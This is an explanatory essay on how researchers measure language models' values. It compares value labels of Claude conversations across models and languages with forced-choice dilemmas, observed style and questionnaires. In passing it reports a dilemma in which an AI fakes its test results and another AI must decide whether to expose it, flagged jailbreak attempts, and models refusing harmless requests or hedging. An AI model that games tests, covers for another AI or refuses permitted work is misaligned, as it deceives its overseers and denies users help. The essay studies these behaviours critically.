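The labels also depend on the prompt. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was prompted to identify values that users explicitly expressed, it labelled 45.1% of conversations as containing them. When it was prompted to classify how the assistant responded to values that users expressed or strongly implied, it labelled 64.3% as containing such values. The model and the conversations were the same, so the 19-point difference probably comes from how much inference each prompt allowed.

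Some labels reflect the user more than Claude. If someone asks for a prayer, the labeller may record "religious devotion", and Huang and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether this value can be attributed to Claude. In 20.1% of the supportive conversations where the user displayed a value, Claude displayed the same one, so a model can seem to value authenticity because its users do.

### Four axes

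For Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and took users' values into account. They sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, about 5,000 for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. A Claude model marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, this labeller was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models being compared.

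The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together. Responses labelled "warm" are often also labelled "encouraging" and less often "rigorous", so one axis can run from warmth to rigour. If encouragement and positive framing each counted as +1 on this axis, and accuracy and rigour as −1, a conversation with encouragement, positive framing and accuracy would score +1. If conversations with the same task, topic and user values averaged +0.4, this one would be 0.6 warmer than expected. The real axes give each of the 339 values its own weight, and most of the weights are small.

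These are the models' average positions on three of the four axes, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations:

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference (accommodating the user) or caution (reducing harm) | 0.14 towards deference | 0.09 towards deference | 0.24 towards caution |
| Warmth (encouragement, positive framing) or rigour (accuracy, transparency) | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.10 towards rigour | about 0.07 towards rigour |
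| Depth (nuance, critical thinking) or brevity (conciseness, compliance) | 0.14 towards brevity | 0.08 towards brevity | 0.23 towards depth |

The fourth axis runs from candour, which includes honesty and intellectual humility, to execution, which includes optimisation and a focus on results. Opus 4.7 leans towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

The 0.07 for Opus 4.7 is inferred from the other two models' positions. The sample has about the same number of conversations from each model, so the three positions on an axis should average roughly zero. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as leaning furthest towards rigour, but Opus 4.6 leans furthest on these figures.

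The differences between models are small compared with those between conversations. The largest gap in the table is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. If the scores are normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time.

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in the labels that remains after the controls. If the 339 labels were unrelated and equally variable, four axes would capture about 4/339, or 1.2%, so the axes reflect a real pattern. But they leave out the other 85%, so two responses with the same position on all four axes can express quite different values.

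The Decoder also reports that two of the axes do not pair true opposites, since depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, and so could candour and execution. A score near the middle of either axis may therefore mean that a response expressed both sides or neither.

Claude's expressed values also varied by language. It leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, most candid in Dutch and most inclined towards execution in Indonesian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

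### Values or register?

Much of this could reflect register rather than values. The warmth in Hindi and Arabic took the form of polite language, humour, playfulness and affirmation of the user's ideas. Depth and brevity are closely related to response length, which is not among the controls Anthropic lists. A longer answer has room for more nuance and caveats. Users had already remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and the currency-trading example shows how a hedge can be labelled as a value.

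The languages differed most on the warmth–rigour and candour–execution axes. If different politeness conventions were the cause, one would expect to see differences on the warmth axis. In *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, Tran (2026) presented the study to general readers largely as a finding about tone and suggested that people who want a friendlier Claude could switch languages.

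Some of the differences between models seem to go beyond style. Opus 4.7 more often warned about risks unprompted, challenged false assumptions and criticised users' work. Suppose a tenant wants help polishing a letter to their landlord refusing to pay rent until the heating works. One model only polishes the letter, while another also warns that withholding rent could lead to eviction. Whether the warning is blunt or gentle, the tenant may decide not to send the letter. A model that regularly adds such warnings gives more weight to possible harm, at least in what it writes.

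The axis score doesn't separate these two kinds of evidence. A response could score as more cautious because it contains a useful warning, or because the labeller labelled repeated uses of "may" and "might" as "responsible communication". The list of distinctive behaviours doesn't separate them either, because it comes from short descriptions that the labelling model wrote. Hedging may itself be a disposition, but users of the scores need to know how much of the caution is hedging.

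Researchers could instead count the responses that name a risk the user hadn't raised. Removing hedges and courtesies from them shouldn't change that count.

Anthropic used a classifier that comes closer to this in a study of personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Its criteria for sycophancy were whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It labelled 9% of all the conversations sycophantic, but 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Applying these criteria still requires judgement, but a polite response that disagrees with the user should not be labelled sycophantic.

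### Do the impressions validate the axes?

Anthropic's main evidence for the axes is that they match what people already thought of the models. Staff had described Opus 4.7 as relatively transparent, honest and humble, and the company's launch post for Sonnet 4.6 had called that model warm. Anthropic concludes that the method is probably "tracking something real" about how the models behave.

The match is evidence that the labels aren't pure noise, which would have made Sonnet 4.6 the warmest of the three models only a third of the time. But users and staff based their impressions on Claude's responses, and the labeller classified the same kind of text. If Opus 4.7 merely sounded more careful, both the people and the labeller would describe it as more cautious. The Decoder adds that the profiles match Anthropic's own descriptions, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

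The match is also less close than it appears. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 is known for rigour, but its implied lean towards rigour (0.07) is smaller than Opus 4.6's. The launch post for Sonnet 4.6 called the model honest as well as warm, yet candour is not among its main leans. Both can be true, because the axes only compare the three models, and an honest model need not be the most candid of them. But these impressions are so vague that it is easy to count the matches and explain away the mismatches.

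A prediction made in advance would be more convincing. Anthropic suggests changing a model's character training or system prompt and checking whether its expressed values shift as predicted. As in the rent-cap test, the researchers would also need a version that gives the same advice in a more careful tone, whose caution score should stay the same.

### The same labels in Arabic and English

To compare languages, researchers also have to assume that the labeller applies the same standard in each. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same level of a trait should get the same score, whichever group they belong to. Arabic speakers routinely use many courteous phrases. If the labeller counts these as warmth and Arabic speakers don't, it will rate Claude as warmer in Arabic than Arabic-speaking users find it.

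Suppose that 40% of Claude's responses are warm in both English and Arabic, and the labeller recognises 90% of these. It also mislabels 5% of the other English responses and 15% of the other Arabic ones as warm. It will then label 39% of the English responses and 45% of the Arabic ones as warm. With about 15,500 conversations per language, as in the 2026 study, this difference would be more than ten standard errors from zero, even though Claude is equally warm in both languages.

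The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. The test is sensible because translation changes the language of a conversation while keeping its content largely the same, so it can show whether language affects the labels.

The test needs many conversations to detect a modest bias. If a label changes in 10% of the translated pairs, 100 pairs would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, as large as the false difference in the example. With 800 pairs, the margin would be about 2 points. Translation can change the register, for example by adding the courtesies that Arabic readers expect, so a different label may sometimes be correct. A translated English answer also may not resemble what Claude writes when asked in Arabic.

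Bilingual readers could provide a stronger test by labelling several hundred original responses in each language without seeing the model's labels. Researchers could then correct the totals for the model's error rates in each language. They would first have to decide what equal warmth means, because a phrase that seems effusive in English translation may be ordinary politeness to an Arabic speaker, who might find a response without it cold.

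Anthropic's privacy rules limit who can read Claude conversations, but researchers could run much of this test on WildChat, which is public and multilingual. They could also add a labeller from another company, as Anthropic did when it used GPT-5 to check its political grades. If the two labellers disagreed only on Arabic conversations, that would suggest at least one of them labels Arabic unreliably.

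### What real traffic can and can't provide

Real conversations include requests that researchers might never think to test. Huang and colleagues found labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in around 0.01% of conversations, or about 30 in their sample. Some pointed to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and the researchers passed these to Anthropic's safety teams. A test with a few hundred questions would probably have missed cases this rare.

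Real conversations also show which values a model expresses in the situations its users create. The 2025 sample is good evidence of this for the week it covers, apart from the labelling errors. The 2026 sample is better for comparing languages but less representative of overall use, because it gives Dutch as much weight as English.

However, the models in these studies answered different requests. People choose which model and language to use, and they may bring harder or riskier problems to Opus than to Sonnet. Controls for task and topic help, but "feedback on a business plan" could refer to a student's cake stall or a business funded by a family's life savings, and the second warrants more caution. The controls also rely on a Claude model's labels, so labeling errors can leave some differences between users uncorrected.

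Researchers can avoid this problem by asking every model the same questions. The Argument, an online magazine, describes a small test of this kind with 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Human translators translated the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model answered each one three times. Fifteen questions can't represent everything users ask, but Anthropic could combine the two approaches by giving all three of its models the same sample of real opening messages.

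Ordinary conversations also rarely force a model to choose between values. Anthropic notes that Claude can express warmth and rigour in the same response. Even if it usually expresses both, the labels don't show which it would keep if it had to choose.

Outside researchers can now study Claude's traffic, but not fully independently. In a 2026 Anthropic pilot, groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the partners wrote the questions and were free to publish unwelcome findings. But Claude read the conversations and answered most of the questions, and the partners received only summaries and counts.

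The same document warns that Claude's descriptions of groups of conversations are interpretations, not objective measurements. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even without evidence. For example, it might conclude that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Outside researchers can choose better questions, but someone other than Claude has to read the conversations to check whether the labels are right.

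## Text scores compared with forced choices

Forced choices make a model favor one value over another, which ordinary conversations rarely do. If a model must either tell a patient the truth or spare her feelings, its choice shows which it puts first, at least in that case. Many researchers therefore trust choices more than prose as evidence of priorities. A text score that measured a disposition should predict those choices.

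### From choices to a ranking

Suppose a researcher writes ten dilemmas for each pairing of privacy, honesty and care, 30 in all. A model chooses privacy over honesty 7 times out of 10, privacy over care 8 times and honesty over care 6 times. Privacy wins 15 of its 20 contests, a *win rate* of 0.75. Honesty wins 9 (0.45) and care 6 (0.30), so the ranking is privacy, honesty, care.

A plain win rate flatters a value that mostly faces weak rivals. *Elo ratings*, which chess organisations use to rank players, allow for this. Every value starts with the same rating, and after each dilemma the winner takes points from the loser, more of them if the win was unexpected. The expected chance that value A beats value B is

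**1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))**

so a value rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

Now suppose that a classifier finds honesty in 60% of the model's free-text answers to the same dilemmas, privacy in 50% and care in 20%. *Spearman's rank correlation* compares the two rankings using the difference *d* between each value's two positions, where *n* is the number of values:

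**rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))**

Honesty and privacy each differ by one place between the two rankings and care by none, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. This is weak evidence of agreement, because half of all possible orderings of three values would give a correlation at least that high. Adding values reduces the uncertainty only slowly. A rank correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.86 with ten values, and 0.01 to 0.80 with sixteen.

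### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists reserve the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from people's actual choices, but studies of language models use it more loosely. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) call a model's yes-or-no answer about a general principle its stated preference, and its choice between two options in a specific scenario its revealed preference. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also have models choose between two options, but call the results stated preferences. In both studies the model only names an option, and nothing happens as a result.

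*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LitmusValues, which ranks 16 values by a model's choices in 3,000 scenarios called AIRiskDilemmas. In one scenario, an AI finds that another AI has faked its test results, but exposing the fraud would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values behind each action, so a decision to report it counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Elo ratings turn these wins into a ranking.

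Chiu and colleagues also asked two models directly which of two values mattered more. The rankings from these answers correlated with the rankings from the dilemmas at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. With 16 values, the confidence interval around −0.318 runs from about −0.70 to 0.21, so the data rule out a close match but don't show that the models chose the opposite of what they said.

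The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models misreported their values, since the two questions may be about different things. Gu and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then vary a scenario so that a car must hit two people to save five. Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. Gu and colleagues also ask whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then tell the model to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". Neither option is neutral, and only the model's choices across many jobs could show whether it follows a stereotype.

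### Free text and choices from the same models

The comparisons so far involve no free text, but Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short choices with long answers from ten small open models. For the short choices, each model picked one of two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Several values support each action, so Nair and Wang scored the 301 values with TrueSkill, a system that rates individual players from team results.

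For the long version, each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, starting with those that reflected its most important values. GPT-4o split the text into arguments and assigned values to each. The earlier a value first appeared, the higher its score. For example, a value that first appeared in the second of ten arguments had a position of 0.2. The researchers averaged each value's positions over all the answers that mentioned it.

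Nair and Wang describe the correlation between the short and long versions as weak at every length, though it rose modestly after the models were trained to follow instructions. Long answers of different lengths also correlated only weakly with each other, so the text measure was not very consistent.

The scoring may explain part of this. Each value's average leaves out answers that don't mention it, so a value that appears in only one of 1,360 answers, in the opening argument, outranks one that opens half the answers and comes third in the rest. Hedging is a less likely explanation, because the scores depend on the order of the arguments, not on how firmly the model makes them.

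ConflictScope, a 2025 study by Andy Liu and colleagues, compares multiple-choice conflicts between values with open-ended interaction. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues report in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that the models in that study shifted from "protective" values, such as avoiding harm, towards "personal" ones, such as the user's autonomy, when they no longer had to pick an option. Random noise would not consistently favour one group of values, but the shift could come from either the models or the scoring. A reply that helps with a risky plan and adds a warning serves both autonomy and harm avoidance, and whoever labels it has to decide which value took priority.

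Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, made the most direct comparison. They gave 35 model configurations 5,144 situations in three formats. The model rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between them in both orders, and wrote a reply of its own. Scoring programs then turned the results into profiles of Schwartz's ten values. These are the median rank correlations for the 17 configurations with complete data:

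| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |

Free text predicted choices less well than ratings did. But ratings have an advantage because they cover the same prepared responses as the choices and use the same value labels. If the program wrongly labels a response as "security", the error enters both the rating and choice profiles and raises their correlation. The free text is labeled separately, so it doesn't share these errors.

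Those errors could be large, since the main scorer found no values in 47% of the free-text answers, while four alternatives found at least one in 96% or more. Three people labelled 200 of the answers and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that their data do not support a single value profile across formats, partly because no configuration had enough scorable text in all four sets of situations.

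The formats can give different results without contradicting each other. For example, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, preferred a different response in all eight of its pairings, and then wrote a reply about legal options and safety. A model writing freely can recommend something that none of the prepared responses contained.

### Replies to politicians

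*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for political stance. Its benchmark, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries. A model answers five multiple-choice questions about its stance on each post, with "neutral" and "not sure" among the options. It then writes a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany a quotation of the post. A judge, Gemma 3 27B, labels both texts as support, opposition, neutral or uncertain.

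For a detailed check, the researchers took 2,000 cases from the smaller Gemma 3 12B and kept the 1,460 in which at least four of the five direct answers agreed:

| Formats compared | Same label |
|---|---|
| Direct answers and reply | 59.8% |
| Direct answers and quote comment | 55.4% |
| Reply and quote comment | 75.8% |
| All three | 48.9% |

The paper's text describes 75.8% as the agreement between direct answers and quote comments, but it has just given 55.4% for that pair, so the higher figure is presumably the agreement between the two written formats. All four figures are simple agreement rates, not correlations, and some of the agreement would occur by chance.

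People rated the Gemma judge's label correct for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 quote comments. If those rates hold, even a perfectly consistent model would seem to agree with its own direct answers only about 80% to 89% of the time. Observed agreement is well below that, so judge errors probably explain only part of the disagreement.

Osman and colleagues also read 30 of the disagreements closely. Only three had wrong labels, while in 22 the response expressed weak or qualified agreement or disagreement. A model might select "support" when asked directly but write a cautious reply that the judge labels neutral. In ten cases, the response addressed a side issue instead of the post's main claim.

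The multiple-choice answers show the same effect without a judge. Training Gemma 3 12B to follow instructions raised its share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1%, and agreement across the five questions fell from 60.8% to 49.5%. When the researchers left out "neutral" and "not sure", agreement was 67.8% before the training and 68.2% after. The training changed how often the model took a side but hardly affected how consistently it picked the same side.

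### When models can answer "depends"

Most tests of stated and revealed preferences don't let a model decline to choose. Mahajan and colleagues reran LitmusValues on 24 models and added two answers, "equal preference" and "depends". They excluded these neutral answers when they ranked the values.

They first allowed neutral answers only in the abstract questions, such as whether honesty matters more than privacy. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. The ranking from the remaining answers matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on only 16 values, but the correlation rose across models. Many of the original forced answers to the abstract questions were probably close to random.

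When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some Mistral models answered almost every dilemma neutrally. If a model takes a side in 2% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain to rank 16 values. The low correlations therefore come mostly from missing data, and don't show that the models' earlier choices were arbitrary.

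This matters for stance scores because a judge will usually label a written "it depends" as neutral. That label could mean that the model has no preference, that its preference depends on facts the question leaves out, or that it prefers one side but habitually doesn't say so. In the dilemmas, many models answered "depends" when they could, but their forced choices can't have been random because they generally agreed with the preferences that models had volunteered. A neutral answer to a concrete question is therefore weak evidence that a model has no leaning. It is better evidence when the question is abstract, where leaving out neutral answers made the ranking more predictive.

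Researchers could follow up each neutral answer with a forced choice, with the options presented in both orders. Suppose a model gives 80 neutral answers about rent caps. If it then picks the cap in 40 cases and a rival policy in 40, scoring the neutral answers as zero loses little information. If it picks the cap in 70, scoring them as zero misses a preference. But that preference appears only when the model is forced to choose, and users who read the original answers would not see it.

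Abstract rankings may also be too general to settle particular cases. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's volunteered ranking in its system prompt, the models' choices did not reliably move closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

### Declared values and stated reasons

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the values models declare with what they choose for ordinary people in difficult situations. Its dataset, VALACT-15K, has 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts. Each option expresses a different Schwartz value, and here, too, picking an option counts as "enacting" its value. Ten models answered these questions and a standard values questionnaire. The declared and enacted profiles correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people.

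The models do only slightly worse than the people, and with ten values the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is well within the margin of error. People show a similar gap between text scores and forced choices, so a gap of this size doesn't show that models lack values.

The models' choices hardly differed. They correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, and the models' average choices correlated with the people's at 0.99. Some options were probably better advice than others. If nearly everyone would tell an unhappy employee to talk to their manager before resigning, giving that advice reveals little about how one adviser's values differ from another's. When all the models choose alike, their choices can't show whether a text score detects real differences between them.

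Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models can name what drives their choices. A model might choose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then name the most important attribute. The researchers used 400 such problems per topic to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute. For example, if the weights are 1.2 for safety and 0.9 for efficacy, being one level safer counts 1.2 in favour of drug A, and being two levels more effective counts 1.8 in favour of drug B. The method then predicts that the model will pick B because of efficacy.

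These predictions matched 80.4% of choices on new problems, so the models chose systematically. But the attribute a model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random naming. In close cases the top two attributes contribute almost equally, so naming the second is hardly a mistake. The inferred attribute may also be wrong, since the method failed to predict about a fifth of the choices.

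*Values in the Wild* counts a value if it appears to influence a response, and a model's explanation is one place to look for signs of that influence. But a labeller could read every explanation correctly and still often miss what drove the decision, which limits what value labels can show.

### Whether choices deserve to be the standard

The case for treating choices as the standard rests largely on their coherence. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They assumed that each outcome has a *utility* that varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that

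**chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's preferences also changed little with translation, rewording or different option labels. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that choices can predict some free text, although a model can hedge more easily when discussing immigration than when naming a painting.

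However, Gu and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt could often reverse a model's choice. The order of the options affected choices in all 18 STONIC configurations with enough data to test it. *GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute over the direction of such format effects. One study found that models' survey answers became close to random after corrections for order and labelling, while another found stronger cultural alignment effects when models were not given a closed list of answers.

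Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects express indifference. A model with no preference might always answer "A", and averaging over both orders of the options correctly turns this into a 50–50 split. They found that averaging made the utilities fit the choices much better. But a strong habit of picking "A" could also override a weak preference, and averaging would again give 50–50. The better fit supports averaging but doesn't prove that the model was indifferent.

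Coherence within a fixed list of options may also not extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, improving that outcome should not make the model less likely to choose it. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%.

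The test is strict because one dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8.5% chance of going the wrong way, about 59% of comparisons would pass. GPT-5.4's choices with reasoning could therefore be mostly sensible and still produce this result. The finding weakens the claim that models have a precise utility function more than the claim that they have rough priorities.

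Economists have long had to judge answers they can't check against a true value, such as how much a household would pay for cleaner rivers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied economists' methods for judging such answers to six models. The models advised a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year. Support should fall as the tax rises, and households should be willing to pay at least as much for a policy that delivers more.

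Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round trials, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When asked for the highest acceptable tax instead, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, although the household in that question earned $100,000. Its votes were perfectly repeatable, but the researchers could learn almost nothing from them about what it thought the policy was worth. It may have voted yes out of habit, and the researchers had not yet tested the options in the other order. In this case the open question was the better measure, even though its answers also depended on the wording.

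Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every test of economic theory that Alexander and Kling could score. But for a household earning $75,000, the models' valuations averaged about four and six times the human estimates, respectively. The researchers conclude that such tests can show that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. They could not compare the models' votes with real payments because models don't make any.

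Even very coherent choices may have little influence on other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. But offering a model an outcome it ranked highly did not improve the quality of its writing.

### What a mismatch between text and choice shows

Suppose a model's answers about rent caps have a mean lean of only 0.1, but it picks the cap over rival housing policies in 85% of forced choices. The judge may have missed cautious support, which human readers could look for in the answers. The model may have hedged, which would be revealed by making it choose a side after each neutral answer. The rival policies may have been unattractive, so researchers should vary them as well as the order of the options. If the difference remains after these checks, the model probably does respond differently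 when it discusses a policy than when it has to choose one.

A mismatch between stance scores and forced choices would rule out using the scores to predict the model's choices, but it would not show that the model's real values are found in its choices rather than its prose. For someone studying what users read, correctly scored answers would still be more relevant evidence than forced choices.

Noise may also explain part of a mismatch. If free-text profiles had a reliability of 0.6 and choice profiles 0.8 (both invented figures), STONIC's median correlation of 0.50 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.72. A researcher can estimate the real reliabilities by repeating both tests with new situations.

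Most of the correlations in these studies also compare only the order of values within one model, such as whether its text and its choices both put honesty above power. Nearly all models put honesty above power, so every model could pass that test even if text scores failed to rank models correctly. Testing a ranking of models requires text scores and choices on the same policy from many models, as in Campbell and Fiske's procedure.

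## Text scores compared with observed behaviour

A model that picks the rent cap in a forced choice has only named an option. Researchers usually want to know how the model will behave, but they use "behaviour" to mean three different things.

Text scores can be compared with three kinds of behaviour. The first is the style of ordinary answers, such as their length, warmth or caution. A tone score should predict style well, because it measures part of the same thing. The second is decisions about people or resources, such as which tenant to accept. A stance score could reasonably predict these if the text and the decision concern the same target. A sentiment score has no target, so there is little reason to expect it to predict them. The third is actions in multi-step tasks, where the model works as an *agent* and uses tools to send messages, edit files or spend money. A stance score can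 predict these only if the model has a disposition that carries over from writing to acting.

### Self-descriptions, judges and people

The most thorough study of ordinary answers is Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). Earlier work, including *The Personality Illusion* (2025), had reported that models' descriptions of themselves don't match their behaviour. Contreras suspected that the mismatch might arise because the questionnaires asked about human traits. Contreras's new questionnaire has 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and a statistical analysis of the answers yielded five traits.

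The models also answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, which gave 2,500 answers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged these answers, but none of them rated models from its own developer. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300. These are the correlations across the 25 models, with 95% intervals:

| Trait | Judges and people | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges |
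|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 0.59 (0.06 to 0.86) | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.72) |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | 0.25 (−0.21 to 0.59) | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.14 (−0.30 to 0.50) |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | 0.63 (0.18 to 0.84) | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.43 to 0.12) |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.55 (0.25 to 0.77) | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | −0.11 (−0.45 to 0.26) |
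| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles) | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.82) | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.20 (−0.12 to 0.49) |
| Average | 0.51 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.23) |

Noise in the human ratings partly explains why agreement between the LLM judges and people averaged only 0.51. The reliability of those ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so even perfect judges could have reached only about 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the trait. The judges reached 77% of that ceiling on average, so they can detect real differences in how models write. They did worst on deference, at 45% of the ceiling. Deference includes withholding judgement, which is close to hedging, so the evidence for the judges is weakest on the trait that matters most for measuring stance.

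The models' self-descriptions hardly tracked the human ratings. The upper limit of 0.18 rules out a moderate relationship on average, but not for every trait. Guardedness is the most informative case because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

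Judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges were measuring little more than length, which a program can count directly. Part of the gap comes from noise in the human ratings, which had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that raises 0.44 to about 0.79, so people may rely on length nearly as much as the judges do. Researchers who score an abstract quality such as nuance should check how closely the scores follow word count.

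Contreras also counted refusal phrases with a word list. The counts correlated with people's ratings of guardedness at −0.42 (−0.65 to −0.12), so a researcher who used the list to rank models by caution would have tended to get the order backwards. The counts correlated with the models' self-described guardedness at 0.39, with an interval that includes zero. Contreras checked the list against people's ratings first and discarded it, but someone who checked it only against self-descriptions might well have kept it.

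The pattern was similar for responsiveness. Self-descriptions agreed with the judges at 0.53 but with people at only 0.18, and controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the agreement with the judges. The models may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like and apply it both when they describe themselves and when they grade others. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the two figures has a p-value of 0.042 in a single uncorrected test.

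Most of these results are imprecise because there are only 25 models. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Several of the 25 also come from the same developers and probably share training data. Because the five traits describe style, the study provides little evidence about whether judges read political or moral values correctly.

### Why a questionnaire can't settle the matter

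Questionnaires are a convenient but unreliable standard for checking text scores, because models' answers often depend more on the answer scale than on the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models on 29 scales and tasks that measure personality and attitudes to risk.

A balanced questionnaire mixes ordinary items, such as "I worry about things", with reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the ordinary items and disagrees with the reversed ones. A respondent who simply prefers high numbers agrees with both. Leaving out random noise, the average answers are:

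**ordinary items = trait + bias**

**reversed items = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias**

Solving for the two unknowns gives:

**trait = midpoint + (ordinary − reversed) / 2**

**bias = (ordinary + reversed) / 2 − midpoint**

If a model answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5, its estimated trait is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is +1. The model would score 4 for anxiety on a questionnaire with only ordinary items and 2 on one with only reversed items.

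If respondents in a group differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the ordinary items will have low averages on the reversed ones. In a sample of 20,993 people, the correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits. In the 56 models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. If the correlation is ρ, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents, or 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

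Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so this isn't simply a habit of saying yes. Studies of yes-or-no questions also find leanings in both directions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 37,975 question variations and found that models leaned towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

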